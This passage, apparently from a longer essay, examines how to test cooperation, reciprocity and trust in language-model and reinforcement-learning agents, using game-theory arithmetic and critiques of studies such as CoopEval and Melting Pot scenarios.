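An agent built on a language model can read the rules, so it doesn't need a billion steps of practice to learn that cleaning a river helps apples grow. *CoopEval* tests whether such agents cooperate once they understand the incentives, using four short games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game about sharing the returns on an investment, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers are tempted to undercut each other. The researchers tested six settings, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They ran every possible match-up three times and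 collected more than 50,000 decisions.

The researchers also varied the arrangements under which the models played. The scores in the table run from 0%, what the models would earn if everyone defected, to 100%, if everyone cooperated. For the last column, they simulated a population in which better-scoring models gradually replace worse ones.

| Arrangement | How it works | All models equally common | After selection |
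|---|---|---|---|
| None | One round, no further contact | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | Same partner, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | New partner each round, with a record of its past play | 32% | not measured |
| Reputation, longer record | As above, plus the play of its earlier partners | 23% | not measured |
| Mediator | Players may let a third party with a published plan choose for them | 70% | 100% |
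| Contract | Players may agree on payments that depend on what each does | 80% | 100% |

The prompt told each model to maximise its own points, and in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting does that. The 7% therefore shows that the models followed the instruction, but it doesn't show how they would treat a partner if left to choose their own aims. GPT-4o, the oldest model, still cooperated about half the time in three of the four games.

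The other rows measure something slightly different from cooperation as defined above, because each arrangement can make cooperation profitable. Suppose the partner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a grim reciprocator. With an 80% chance of another round, a game lasts five rounds on average, so steady cooperation earns an average of 5 × 2 = 10 points. Defecting from the start earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, of which there are four on average, for a total of 7. A selfish player would therefore cooperate, and the models most often gave their own gain as the reason for their choices. *CoopEval* is good evidence that models can find and keep up a profitable arrangement with one another, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a net loss for the group's sake. Its partners were also other models, whose behaviour the testers did not fix.

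More information about the past did not help in the reputation games. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of such information in much longer games. For each of seven open-weight models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B, they had two or three copies play the same four types of game with each other for up to 500 rounds. They prompted the models to aim for long-term reward and told them that another round would almost certainly follow. They varied how many past rounds a model could see, from none to 80.

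With no history, most models cooperated little. Adding a round or two of history often raised cooperation. Gemma-3-12B, for example, went from 2.7% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell again as the history grew longer. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of its Prisoner's Dilemma choices with two rounds of history and 20.6% with 80. In the public goods game, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate fell from 75.4% to 4.0%. In the remaining ten combinations, cooperation stayed high.

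Cooperation fell mainly because the models were responding to old defections still in view, rather than because the prompt was long. When Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in view in the trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. Models often cooperated even less over long histories when they wrote out their reasoning. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the trust game when it answered directly and in 6.9% when it reasoned first.

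Since the partners were copies that reacted to each other, the falling cooperation rates don't show which player started the decline. A further experiment comes closer to an answer by pairing a copy that could see two rounds of history with one that could see 80. In the trust game, the copy with the longer history cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout, but both copies were still adapting to each other.

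Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on samples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game and from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, which it had not trained on. They take this as evidence that forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation. However, 98% of the training samples ended in a decision to cooperate, and the model then played copies of itself. A model that had learned to always cooperate would produce the same figures. A few episodes against a bot that always defects would distinguish the two explanations.

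### Whether a test should reward unconditional cooperation

Always cooperating can be a flaw in a model, because defectors can exploit such a model, as they did in 2021. In the contract games of *CoopEval*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes "overly nice" and earned 56% on the scale above, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. An agent that always cooperates also harms others, because it leaves them the burden of punishing defectors and helps defectors prosper.

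The usual reply is that a test should reward contingent cooperation, meaning cooperation that depends on what the partners do. Leibo and colleagues concluded this from their results in Clean Up. But neither of the two obvious scores rewards it automatically. An example is ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs given at the start of this section, and three partners: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and one that plays tit-for-tat.

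| Tested agent | With the cooperator | With the defector | With tit-for-tat | Agent's total | Total for both players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 110 |
| Always defects | 30 | 10 | 12 | 52 | 71 |
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | 9 | 20 | 49 | 101 |

The agent that always defects has the highest return of its own because it earns 30 points against the cooperator. If agents are ranked by joint return instead, the agent that always cooperates comes first, since the defector's points are included in its score. Tit-for-tat is second in both rankings. If the tester removes the cooperator from the set of partners, tit-for-tat has the highest return of its own, with 29 points against 22 for the defector and 20 for the cooperator.

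The tester could instead score the choices, counting it as correct to cooperate with the first and third partners and to defect against the second. Tit-for-tat then gets 29 out of 30 right, the unconditional cooperator 20 and the defector 10. Most people would expect this ranking, but it depends on the tester's judgement that exploiting a harmless partner is wrong. The payoffs alone do not imply that judgement, and it is better to state it openly than to hide it in the choice of bots.

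It also matters what cooperation depends on. An agent that copies its partners would stop cleaning the river as soon as it saw three free riders in the orchard, and if every agent did so, there would be no apples. The shared-reward agents that kept cleaning earned little in that scenario, but the self-interested ones earned nothing. In Commons Harvest with six greedy visitors, by contrast, the visitors ate most of the apples that other agents spared. The right response to defectors therefore depends on whether a contribution still helps the group, and a tester has to work that out for each scenario before deciding which behaviour deserves the higher score.

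## Testing reciprocity

An agent reciprocates when its cooperation depends on whether its partner has cooperated. A test can show this only if the agent meets partners that behave differently from one another, and at least some of them should respond to what the agent does. Melting Pot's two-player Prisoner's Dilemma has ten scenarios that share a map and payoffs and differ only in the partner bot.

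### Ten partners for one game

| The bot | What a good score requires |
|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defecting every time |
| Always defects | Noticing this and defecting too |
| Does one or the other, without notice | Finding out which |
| One-strike grim: cooperates until the agent defects once, then defects for good | Restraint |
| Two-strike grim: the same, but after two defections | Restraint |
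| Tit-for-tat | Restraint, and forgiveness if a feud starts |
| Noisy tit-for-tat: sometimes defects when it should cooperate | Forgiveness |
| Cooperates for a while, then defects | Withdrawing cooperation in time |
| Defects until the agent punishes it by defecting, then plays tit-for-tat | Punishment, then a return to cooperation |
| The same, but then plays noisy tit-for-tat | Punishment, then forgiveness |

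Agapiou and colleagues point out that the best reply to the first three bots is to defect every time. But the agent isn't told which bot it has met, and defecting to find out can lose it many points. Suppose the two players meet 50 times and each either fully cooperates or fully defects, so the rewards are the 3, 5, 0 and 1 of the plain game. Steady cooperation with the one-strike grim bot earns 150. An agent that defects at the first meeting earns 5, and then at most 1 point in each of the other 49 meetings, for a total of 54. The two-strike bot ignores a single defection, so an agent that defects once and then cooperates earns 152. Defecting at the first meeting therefore gains 2 points or loses 96, and it is worthwhile on average only if the probability that the bot allows a second strike is at least 98%.

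Forgiveness matters when the bot makes mistakes. If a noisy tit-for-tat bot defects by mistake against an agent that plays strict tit-for-tat, the agent retaliates at the next meeting, the bot retaliates at the one after, and the two keep taking turns defecting. Each then averages 2.5 points per meeting instead of 3. If the bot makes another mistake while they are alternating, both defect at the same meeting, and since each copies the other, they defect for the rest of the episode. When the bot makes a mistake in one of every ten cooperative moves, a strict tit-for-tat agent averages about 90 points over 50 meetings and spends nearly half of them in mutual defection. An agent that always cooperates averages 135.

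With the bots that defect until punished, cooperating every time earns nothing. Strict tit-for-tat punishes them, but may not get them to cooperate. If one defection counts as punishment and the bot then copies the agent's last move, the bot answers that defection with its own, the agent copies it, and both keep defecting. Strict tit-for-tat then earns 49 points, one fewer than an agent that always defects. An agent that punishes once and then cooperates again, accepting one more loss, earns 142. Agapiou and colleagues advise cooperating once the bot is consistently doing so, but this works only if the bot starts cooperating first.

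### How the mix of partners decides the ranking

Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation both earn 150 points against a tit-for-tat bot, so a tester cannot use that scenario to distinguish a reciprocator from an agent that cooperates with everyone. Against a defector, tit-for-tat earns 49 points and unconditional cooperation earns 0, but unconditional defection earns 50, almost the same as tit-for-tat. A tester therefore needs at least two partners to distinguish all three by their returns.

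The table gives the returns from 50 meetings with each of four partners, and the effect of adding a second pure cooperator to the set.

| Tested agent | Cooperator | Defector | One-strike grim | Tit-for-tat | Total | Total with a second cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 150 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 450 | 600 |
| Always defects | 250 | 50 | 54 | 54 | 408 | 658 |
| Tit-for-tat | 150 | 49 | 150 | 150 | 499 | 649 |

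With four partners tit-for-tat comes first and unconditional defection last. With one more cooperator, unconditional defection comes first, as it did in the earlier ten-round example. More generally, for a set with c pure cooperators, d pure defectors and r reciprocators (tit-for-tat or one-strike grim),

(return from always defecting) − (return from tit-for-tat) = 100c + d − 96r

Defection therefore wins whenever the set of partners contains at least as many pure cooperators as reciprocators. Pure defectors barely affect this comparison, though they are the partners that show whether an agent cooperates unconditionally.

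We can apply the same arithmetic to Melting Pot's ten bots if we assume that the noisy bots make a mistake 10% of the time and that the bot that turns to defection does so halfway through. Tit-for-tat then earns a total of 1,036, unconditional defection 920 and unconditional cooperation 885. Reciprocity does well largely because six of the ten bots respond to the agent's moves. The designers had good reasons to include so many, but the ranking depends on that choice, so a tester who reports an average should say which partners it covers.

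### Thresholds and spite in Coins

In Coins, a player defects by taking coins of the partner's colour, each of which earns it 1 point and costs the partner 2. If two equally quick players collect every coin between them, the average reward for each coin that appears is as follows:

| The two players | Reward per coin |
|---|---|
| Both take only their own colour | 0.5 each |
| One takes every coin it can | 0.75 to that player, −0.25 to the other |
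| Both take every coin they can | 0 each |

These payoffs have the same order as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but there are no separate meetings, so the bots need a rule for how many thefts count as a defection. The generous reciprocator, described above, defects after a third theft within 150 steps. The harsh one defects for 100 steps after a single theft. Agapiou and colleagues say that cooperation gives the highest score with both. But an agent that knew the generous bot's threshold could steal two coins in every 150 steps without being punished. A little theft in this scenario therefore doesn't show that an agent has failed to understand its partner.

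Two further bots begin their punishment spitefully, going first for coins of the agent's colour even when others are easier to reach. The generous version does this for 75 steps after a third theft, takes coins of either colour for another 75, and then cooperates again. Three more thefts within 150 steps restart the sequence. The harsh version is spiteful for 50 steps after one theft and moves on only if the agent has stopped stealing.

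An agent can therefore restore cooperation only by accepting the punishment without retaliating. Tit-for-tat would fail here after one early mistake, because it would retaliate against the bot's thefts and so prolong them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, some bots reward the agent for retaliating. To do well in both games, an agent has to recognise whether it is being punished or exploited.

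The remaining three scenarios use a pure cooperator, a pure defector, and a bot that may be either. A greedy agent earns the most with these partners.

None of the agents that Agapiou and colleagues trained learned to cooperate in Coins. This isn't apparent from the published scores, which run from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best, because an agent acting at random did so badly that all the others look good by comparison. The researchers discovered the failure by watching the agents play. An agent that never cooperates cannot show reciprocity, so it makes sense to check whether agents cooperate within their own group before testing them with these bots.

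### Cleaners who wait for others

Reciprocity in a group raises a further problem, since an agent cannot reward one player without rewarding the rest. In Clean Up, where players have to leave the orchard to clean the river that feeds it, the conditional bots respond to how many others are cleaning:

| Tested agents | Bots | When the bots clean |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 reciprocator | When at least two others are cleaning |
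| 6 | 1 "nice" reciprocator | For the first 200 steps in any case, then on the same condition |
| 6 | 1 "suspicious" reciprocator | When at least three others are cleaning |
| 5 | 2 suspicious reciprocators | The same |
| 2 | 5 suspicious reciprocators | The same |

With a single bot, the tested agents have to keep cleaning, because the bot stops when they do. Two suspicious bots require less cleaning from the tested agents, because each bot counts the other as a cleaner. Three tested agents have to clean before the bots start, but two are then enough to keep the bots cleaning.

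The scenario with five suspicious bots reverses the lesson. Once all five are cleaning, each sees four others at work, which is more than it needs, and the group carries on by itself. The visitors can help once at the start and eat apples for the rest of the episode. A high score in this scenario is therefore evidence of free-riding after one contribution, even though every bot in it is a reciprocator. (Agapiou and colleagues say that starting the bots takes at least three cleaners, but only two visitors take part. Anyone using this scenario should check in the software what actually sets the bots off.)

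A better test of reciprocity here would compare how much pollution the agents remove when several others are cleaning with how much they remove when nobody else is. Even then, an agent that cleans less when others stop may be withholding help from free riders, or it may not expect to get the river clean by itself.

### The reciprocity index

A tester can also measure reciprocity directly, by comparing how often the agent cooperates after the partner has cooperated with how often it does so after the partner has defected:

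reciprocity index = P(cooperate | partner just cooperated) − P(cooperate | partner just defected)

Suppose an agent's partners made 200 cooperative moves and 200 defections. The agent cooperated after 180 of the cooperative moves and 60 of the defections, so its index is 180/200 − 60/200 = 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Strict tit-for-tat has an index of 1, and an agent that always cooperates or always defects has an index of 0. A negative index means the agent cooperates more often after a defection than after a cooperative move.

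The second rate in the formula, 0.30 in this example, is the agent's forgiveness rate. It should always appear next to the index, because agents with the same index can differ in how much they forgive. An agent that cooperates 60% of the time after cooperation and never after defection also has an index of 0.60, but would do much worse with a partner that makes mistakes. Forgiveness lowers the index, so the highest index is not necessarily the best. With the noisy bot, strict tit-for-tat has the highest possible index and earns about 90 points, while unconditional cooperation has an index of 0 and earns 135.

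The 400 moves in the example are not independent observations, because an early event in an episode can affect every later choice. For instance, one defection against a grim bot produces a long run of defections with the same cause. Suppose the data come from ten episodes, each with 20 cooperative moves and 20 defections by the partner. The agent may have forgiven six defections in every episode, or all of them in three episodes and none in the other seven. Both give a forgiveness rate of 0.30. If each defection were an independent observation, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. But if the agent settles on one response per episode, there are only ten independent observations, and the margin is about 28 points.

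A better way to estimate the uncertainty is to resample whole episodes. The tester draws ten episodes at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, computes the index, and does this several thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Adding episodes will usually narrow this interval more than lengthening them.

### Conditional cooperation in language models

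Language-model agents can play like reciprocators. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes a tournament in which such agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against 240 classical strategies and did as well as the best of them, sometimes better. The agents tended not to defect first, retaliated when provoked, and adapted quickly when a partner changed strategy mid-game.

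Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, computed the reciprocity index for 25 models. The data come from ten games, mostly variants of the Prisoner's Dilemma and public goods games, each lasting ten rounds. The partners included 13 fixed strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, such as tit-for-tat, grim and unconditional defection. A selection of the results shows how much the models differ:

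| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 0.71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 0.28 |
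| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −0.08 |

The gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano is far too large to be due to chance, but finer distinctions are less certain. Affonso calls Claude Opus 4.6 a "strict reciprocator" and the three Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" because the Gemini models forgave fewer than 3% of defections. But the percentages imply that Claude Opus 4.6 forgave 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro 5 of 181, a difference of three decisions. GPT-4.1 forgave even fewer than Gemini 3 Pro and is still classed as a strict reciprocator. Tit-for-tat also never cooperates immediately after a defection, so identifying a grudge requires checking whether the agent resumes cooperation after its partner does.

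The announced game length and the choice of partners also affect the numbers. The prompt told the models that the game would last ten rounds, and some of them, including Gemini 3 Pro, always defected in the last one. An agent that played tit-for-tat with a cooperator but defected in the last round would cooperate in eight of its nine responses, so its rate after cooperation would be 89% instead of 100%. The nine larger models faced only fixed strategies, usually once per game, while the 16 cheaper ones also played each other. Affonso's confidence intervals treat each round as a separate observation, so they are probably too narrow.

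### Separating reciprocity from repetition

The index can be high even when an agent ignores its partner. For example, an agent might cooperate for 25 meetings and then defect for 25, whatever its partner does. A tit-for-tat partner copies each move one meeting later, so the agent's moves nearly always match the partner's previous move, and the agent's index is 0.92 even though only the partner is reciprocating. Testing the agent with partners whose moves don't depend on its own, such as a bot that follows a random schedule, avoids this problem.

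Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, deal with it by taking the agent's own last move into account. They sort its decisions by what both players did in the previous round, which gives four cooperation rates. In p(CD), for example, the agent cooperated and the partner defected. Two averages then separate the agent's response to its partner from its tendency to repeat itself:

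reciprocity = ½[p(CC) + p(DC)] − ½[p(CD) + p(DD)]

persistence = ½[p(CC) + p(CD)] − ½[p(DC) + p(DD)]

Tit-for-tat scores 1 on reciprocity and 0 on persistence. Han and colleagues had each of five models play 2,000 ten-round games against copies of itself, and resampled whole games to estimate the uncertainty.

| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
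| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.10 | 0.75 |

Each model's choices depended more on its own last move than on its partner's, although the difference was small for Claude Haiku 4.5. Four of the five models still showed some reciprocity, with intervals that exclude zero.

Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in both studies, with an index of 0.63 in Affonso's and a reciprocity of 0.24 here. Removing persistence may explain part of the gap, but the games also differed. Han and colleagues stated the payoffs as penalties, wrote the prompts in five languages, and told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. They also multiplied all the penalties by constants from 0.01 to 1,000. This should not affect a player who cares only about the payoffs, but the cooperation rate of Grok 4.20 varied by as much as 64 percentage points. I would not treat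 either figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 as a fixed property of the model.

Ten rounds are also too few to identify the strategy behind an agent's moves. With a partner that always cooperates, tit-for-tat, grim and unconditional cooperation all produce ten cooperative moves. Han and colleagues compared every game with four standard strategies and, where none fitted, used a trained classifier to pick the closest. Of the games labelled tit-for-tat, 94.6% matched none of the four exactly.

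### Generous partners, extortionate partners and forgiveness

*SODE* (Jung, Oh et al., 2026) tested five small open-weight models with partners whose probability of cooperating depends on both players' last moves. Some partners are generous and help to sustain cooperation, while others are extortionate and take advantage of it. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds with each of four such partners. Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 percentage points more with the generous partners than with the extortionate ones, while the difference for Olmo-3-7B-Think was only 2 points.

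They also compared how often a model cooperated after mutual cooperation and after cooperating but being betrayed. The model's own last move is the same in both cases, so a habit of repeating it cannot produce a difference. Llama-3.1-8B cooperated 28 points more after being betrayed than after mutual cooperation, which is the opposite of reciprocity. Affonso's larger Llama model also had a negative index, so the pattern may not be limited to one experiment.

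When Jung and colleagues added a reminder to the prompt that the best choice in one round may not give the highest total, the difference in how Qwen3-8B treated generous and extortionate partners rose from 53 to 80 points. The instruction-tuned model given the same reminder did not improve. Qwen3-8B could evidently tell the partners apart better than its first score suggested, and the reminder made it act on the difference. A low score without such a reminder is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot reciprocate.

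Another approach is to test whether cooperation changes when reciprocity becomes possible. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares games in which players keep the same partner with games in which partners change. People cooperated more when they kept the same partner, whom they could reward or punish later, while the language models as a group cooperated somewhat less. However, several models cooperated almost all the time with changing partners, which left little room for an increase.

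Forgiveness may also depend on whether the agent can tell a mistake from an attack. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) had copies of Gemma-3-12B play 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which chance reversed 10% of moves. In one game without messages, the players fell into the kind of feud described above for tit-for-tat, each retaliating as the other tried to make peace, until both defected every round. Across the games, agents with no special instructions about honesty returned to cooperation after mutual defection 9% of the time (interval 5 to 14%) when they could not communicate and 22% (18 to 27%) when they could. Most of Melting Pot's tests of forgiveness allow no messages, so an agent that looks unforgiving there might forgive a partner that could explain its moves.

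## Testing trust

An agent trusts a partner when it does something that will leave it worse off if the partner responds badly, hoping that the partner will respond well and both will gain. A partner is trustworthy if it responds well even though it could keep the whole gain for itself. An agent can have one quality without the other, since someone who trusts nobody enough to lend them money may still repay every debt.

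An agent may hand over money without trusting its partner, because it likes to gamble or wants the partner to have the money whether or not any comes back. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) defines trust as voluntary exposure to risk based on beliefs about the other player's behaviour. A test of trust therefore has to isolate the effect of those beliefs.

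### The trust game

The standard test comes from a 1995 experiment by the economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe. A sender and a receiver each start with $10. The sender chooses how much of the $10 to give the receiver, the experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver decides how much to return. The amount sent measures trust, and the amount returned measures trustworthiness.

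If the sender gives s dollars and the receiver returns a fraction r of the tripled amount, the sender ends with

10 − s + 3rs

The sender therefore gains only if the receiver returns more than a third of what they receive. If the sender gives everything and the receiver returns half, the sender ends with $15 and the receiver with $25. If the receiver returns nothing, they end with $0 and $40. A selfish receiver would return nothing in a single round, so a sender who expects this keeps the $10. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan, 2025) cites research in which people typically sent about half.

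### Gift Refinements

Melting Pot includes Gift Refinements, a six-player game modelled on this one. Players collect raw tokens from the map and can consume tokens or give them away one at a time. A raw token turns into three once-refined tokens when a player gives it away, and a once-refined token turns into three twice-refined tokens. Giving away a twice-refined token only transfers it. Consuming any token earns 1 point, however refined it is.

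The table follows a single raw token through a series of gifts between players A and B.

| Step | A holds | B holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picks up a raw token | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A gives it to B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B gives one token back | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| B gives its other two to A | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| A gives four tokens to B | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The players could stop after the third row, with three tokens for A and two for B. A has then risked one token to get three, which is worthwhile if the chance that B returns one is above a third. For the players to reach the full nine tokens, B has to trust A in turn, because B gives up its last two tokens and gains only if A returns at least three. Agapiou and colleagues say the five-four split takes ten gifts, but eight are enough (one, then three, then four). The players can also alternate their gifts so that neither has much at risk at any moment.

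The seven scenarios rarely reward this kind of exchange with a bot:

| Tested agents | Bots | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 givers | Taking their gifts |
| 1 | 5 that never give | Collecting and consuming tokens alone |
| 5 | 1 giver | Taking its gifts, and perhaps giving to one another |
| 5 | 1 that never gives | Giving to one another but not to the bot |
| 1 | 1 giver, 4 that never give | Finding the giver |
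| 1 | 5 "extreme" givers | Taking their gifts or giving to them |
| 5 | 1 "extreme" giver | The same, or giving to one another |

The ordinary givers never stop giving, and they consume whatever they receive, so an agent that trusts one of them with a token loses it. The extreme givers also pass on once-refined tokens, so one token given to them can come back as nine. But they are just as generous to an agent that has never given them anything, so a high score with them doesn't show whether the agent trusted them with its tokens or only took theirs.

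In the scenario with one giver among five partners, the agent has to find out which partner gives. Agapiou and colleagues recommend exchanging gifts with the giver, but they also write that the agent can recognise it by seeing it mine gold, a description evidently copied from Coop Mining. A tester should check in the software whether the giver ever responds to a gift.

The share of its tokens that an agent gives away is more informative about trust than its score. The tester can compare this share when the agent plays with extreme givers and when it plays with bots that never give. Adding a bot that returns one token for each gift and otherwise gives nothing would improve the test further. An agent would earn nothing from this bot by taking but would turn one token into three by trusting it.

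### Boat Race

In Boat Race, six players cross a river in pairs eight times to reach apples on the other bank. They have 75 steps to choose partners before each race, then 225 steps to cross. Anyone who fails to cross in time is out for the rest of the episode.

A rower can paddle or flail. If both rowers paddle, the boat moves one place every three steps. If either flails, the boat has a 10% chance of moving at each step, or one place every ten steps on average. A player who paddles while the partner flails receives a penalty of 0.5. Paddling is therefore an act of trust, because the boat moves more than three times as fast if the partner also paddles, but the player is penalized if the partner flails.

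In the hardest scenario, four of the five bots always flail and one always paddles. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that the agent can either try a new partner in each race until it finds the paddler, or face in a direction that lets it watch all the boats during the first race. If the agent can always sit with the partner it chooses, it races with the paddler an average of six times using the first method, 7.2 times using the second, and 1.6 times if it chooses at random every time.

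Neither method requires much trust. The agent can flail at first, watch its partner and start paddling only when it is safe, although its flailing imposes the penalty on a partner that paddles from the start. A high score mainly shows that the agent can recognise a good partner and remember it. To measure trust, the tester should record whether the agent paddles in the first few steps with a partner it has not yet seen row.

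### Stag Hunt

In the Stag Hunt, hunting hare earns 2 whatever the partner does, while hunting stag earns 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. If p is the probability that the partner hunts stag, hunting stag earns 4p on average, so it is the better choice when p is above one half. An agent can put more or less weight on each choice, as in Melting Pot's Prisoner's Dilemma, just as a sender can give more or less of its $10.

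An agent's first choice tells us much less about its trust when the game is repeated. Suppose an agent meets the same bot 50 times, and the bot always hunts either stag or hare. An agent that always hunts hare earns 100. One that tries stag once and then copies the bot earns 200 with a stag hunter and 98 with a hare hunter. Trying stag is therefore worthwhile if the chance of meeting a stag hunter is above about 2%, so even a very distrustful agent should try it.

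Several scenarios reward watching partners rather than trusting them. In one, three tested agents join five bots, some of which always hunt stag and others hare, and the agents benefit from watching which bots collect stag before approaching them. In another, a single tested agent joins seven hare hunters and should give up on stag, since it cannot force the others to help. An agent that keeps hunting stag there has not learned from its partners, but a tester who measured trust by counting stag choices would mistake this for trust.

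### Controls for generosity and risk

To separate trust from generosity, experimenters use the dictator game, in which the receiver can't return anything. In the version that Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, used, the experimenter still triples the gift, so the possibility of a return is the only difference from the trust game. The amount sent because of a hoped-for return is then

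trust effect = (amount sent in the trust game) − (amount sent in the dictator game)

They had GPT-4 play both games as 53 invented people and compared the results with earlier human experiments.

| Sender | Trust game | Dictator game | Trust effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $6.0 | $3.6 | $2.4 |
| GPT-4 | $6.9 | $6.3 | $0.6 |

GPT-4 trusted more than people did, as measured by the amount of money it sent. But it would have given away about nine-tenths of that money with no chance of a return, and its trust effect was a quarter of the human one. Xie and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity much as people do. The direction of the effect supports this conclusion, but the effect was much smaller than in people and only just statistically significant (p = 0.05, one-tailed).

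A lottery with the same odds controls for risk preference in a trust test. Xie and colleagues offered agents a choice between a fixed sum and a 46% chance of doing better. In one version, the outcome depended on another player who would honour the agent's trust with that probability, and in the other it depended on a gamble. GPT-4 trusted the player in 72% of cases and took the gamble in 21%, compared with 54% and 29% for people. Risk preference cannot explain the gap between the two versions, because the stated odds were the same.

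Generosity might still explain part of the difference, since nobody else benefits from an ordinary gamble. A stricter test uses two games that both include a second player. In each, the agent can take $10 for each player or risk an option that gives both players $15 with probability p. Otherwise, the agent gets $8 and the second player gets $22. The second player decides the outcome of the risky option in one game, and chance decides it in the other. In both games, the risky option has the higher average payoff for the agent when p is above 2/7, or about 29%. If an agent requires a higher p when the second player decides than when chance does, it has a specific aversion to betrayal.

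Trust games with later models also need controls for generosity and attitude to risk, because these models differ from people in both. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models gave away more than people did in a dictator game. In a separate test of risk, GPT and Llama were more cautious than people, while DeepSeek and Qwen were less cautious. Any of these differences could change how much a model sends in a trust game, even if its level of trust is the same. For this reason, *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) paired its trust game for Gemini 2.0 Flash with a dictator game.

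Some experiments leave the sender little uncertainty about how its partner will respond. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard in late 2023 and early 2024. It found that the models sent about as much as people did in a one-round game. But each model played both sides, with 30 games in one request, so it chose its own partner's response. The study used a dictator game only to sort the human players into selfish and unselfish groups, not to measure the models' generosity.

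### Partners with and without a record

The tester can also vary what the agent knows about its partner. The agent can base its trust on evidence if it has a record of the partner's past behavior, but otherwise it has to rely on its general expectations.

Li and colleagues had models play ten rounds as senders against programmed receivers that returned 0, 50 or 100% of the tripled amount. In each round the prompt gave the average returned so far. They scored models by earnings, as a share of the most a sender could have earned with that receiver. Since each dollar sent changes the earnings by a fixed amount, the scores also give the average amount sent per round:

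| Model and instruction | Receiver returns nothing | Returns half | Returns everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, maximise profit | $1 | $7 | $6 |
| o3-mini, maximise profit | $0 | $0 | $1 |
| o3-mini, be helpful | $1 | $9 | $9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, seek risk | $4 | $10 | $10 |
| o3-mini, seek risk | $10 | $10 | $10 |

Li and colleagues describe a collapse in how much OpenAI's reasoning models trust other players, and credit DeepSeek's models with better forward planning. Yet o3-mini distinguished good receivers from bad ones very well when told to be helpful. When told to maximise profit, it sent almost nothing, and a sender that sends nothing never learns whether the receiver would have returned any money. When told to seek risk, it sent everything to a receiver that had never returned anything, which cannot be trust. The experiment had no dictator game or lottery, but sending money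 to a receiver with a visible record of returning nothing is much like playing a dictator game.

The description of a partner can affect how much money a model sends, even when the partner has a good record. *Social Priors* (2026) compares models after "prosocial" and "antisocial" training. After ten exchanges in which the partner had reciprocated, the antisocial models sent $7.3 to a partner described simply as a person and $3.7 to one described as a user of AI assistants. The prosocial models sent about $8.6 to either.

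The two groups expected nearly the same return from the AI user ($14.9 and $15.2), so different beliefs about repayment can't explain why one sent less than half as much as the other. The study also ran a dictator game, in which the prosocial models gave the AI user more on average, so generosity is plausibly part of the explanation, although the antisocial models varied a lot between training runs. With no record, the OLMo model sent an unfamiliar person $3.4 after prosocial training and $1.1 after antisocial training, even though it expected slightly more back after antisocial training. A tester can detect such cases by asking for the expected return as well as the amount sent.

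The number of past rounds shown to an agent can also affect the result. In Liu and colleagues' trust game, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate fell from 51.2% when it was shown two past rounds to 9.5% when it was shown 80.

### Paying to check a partner

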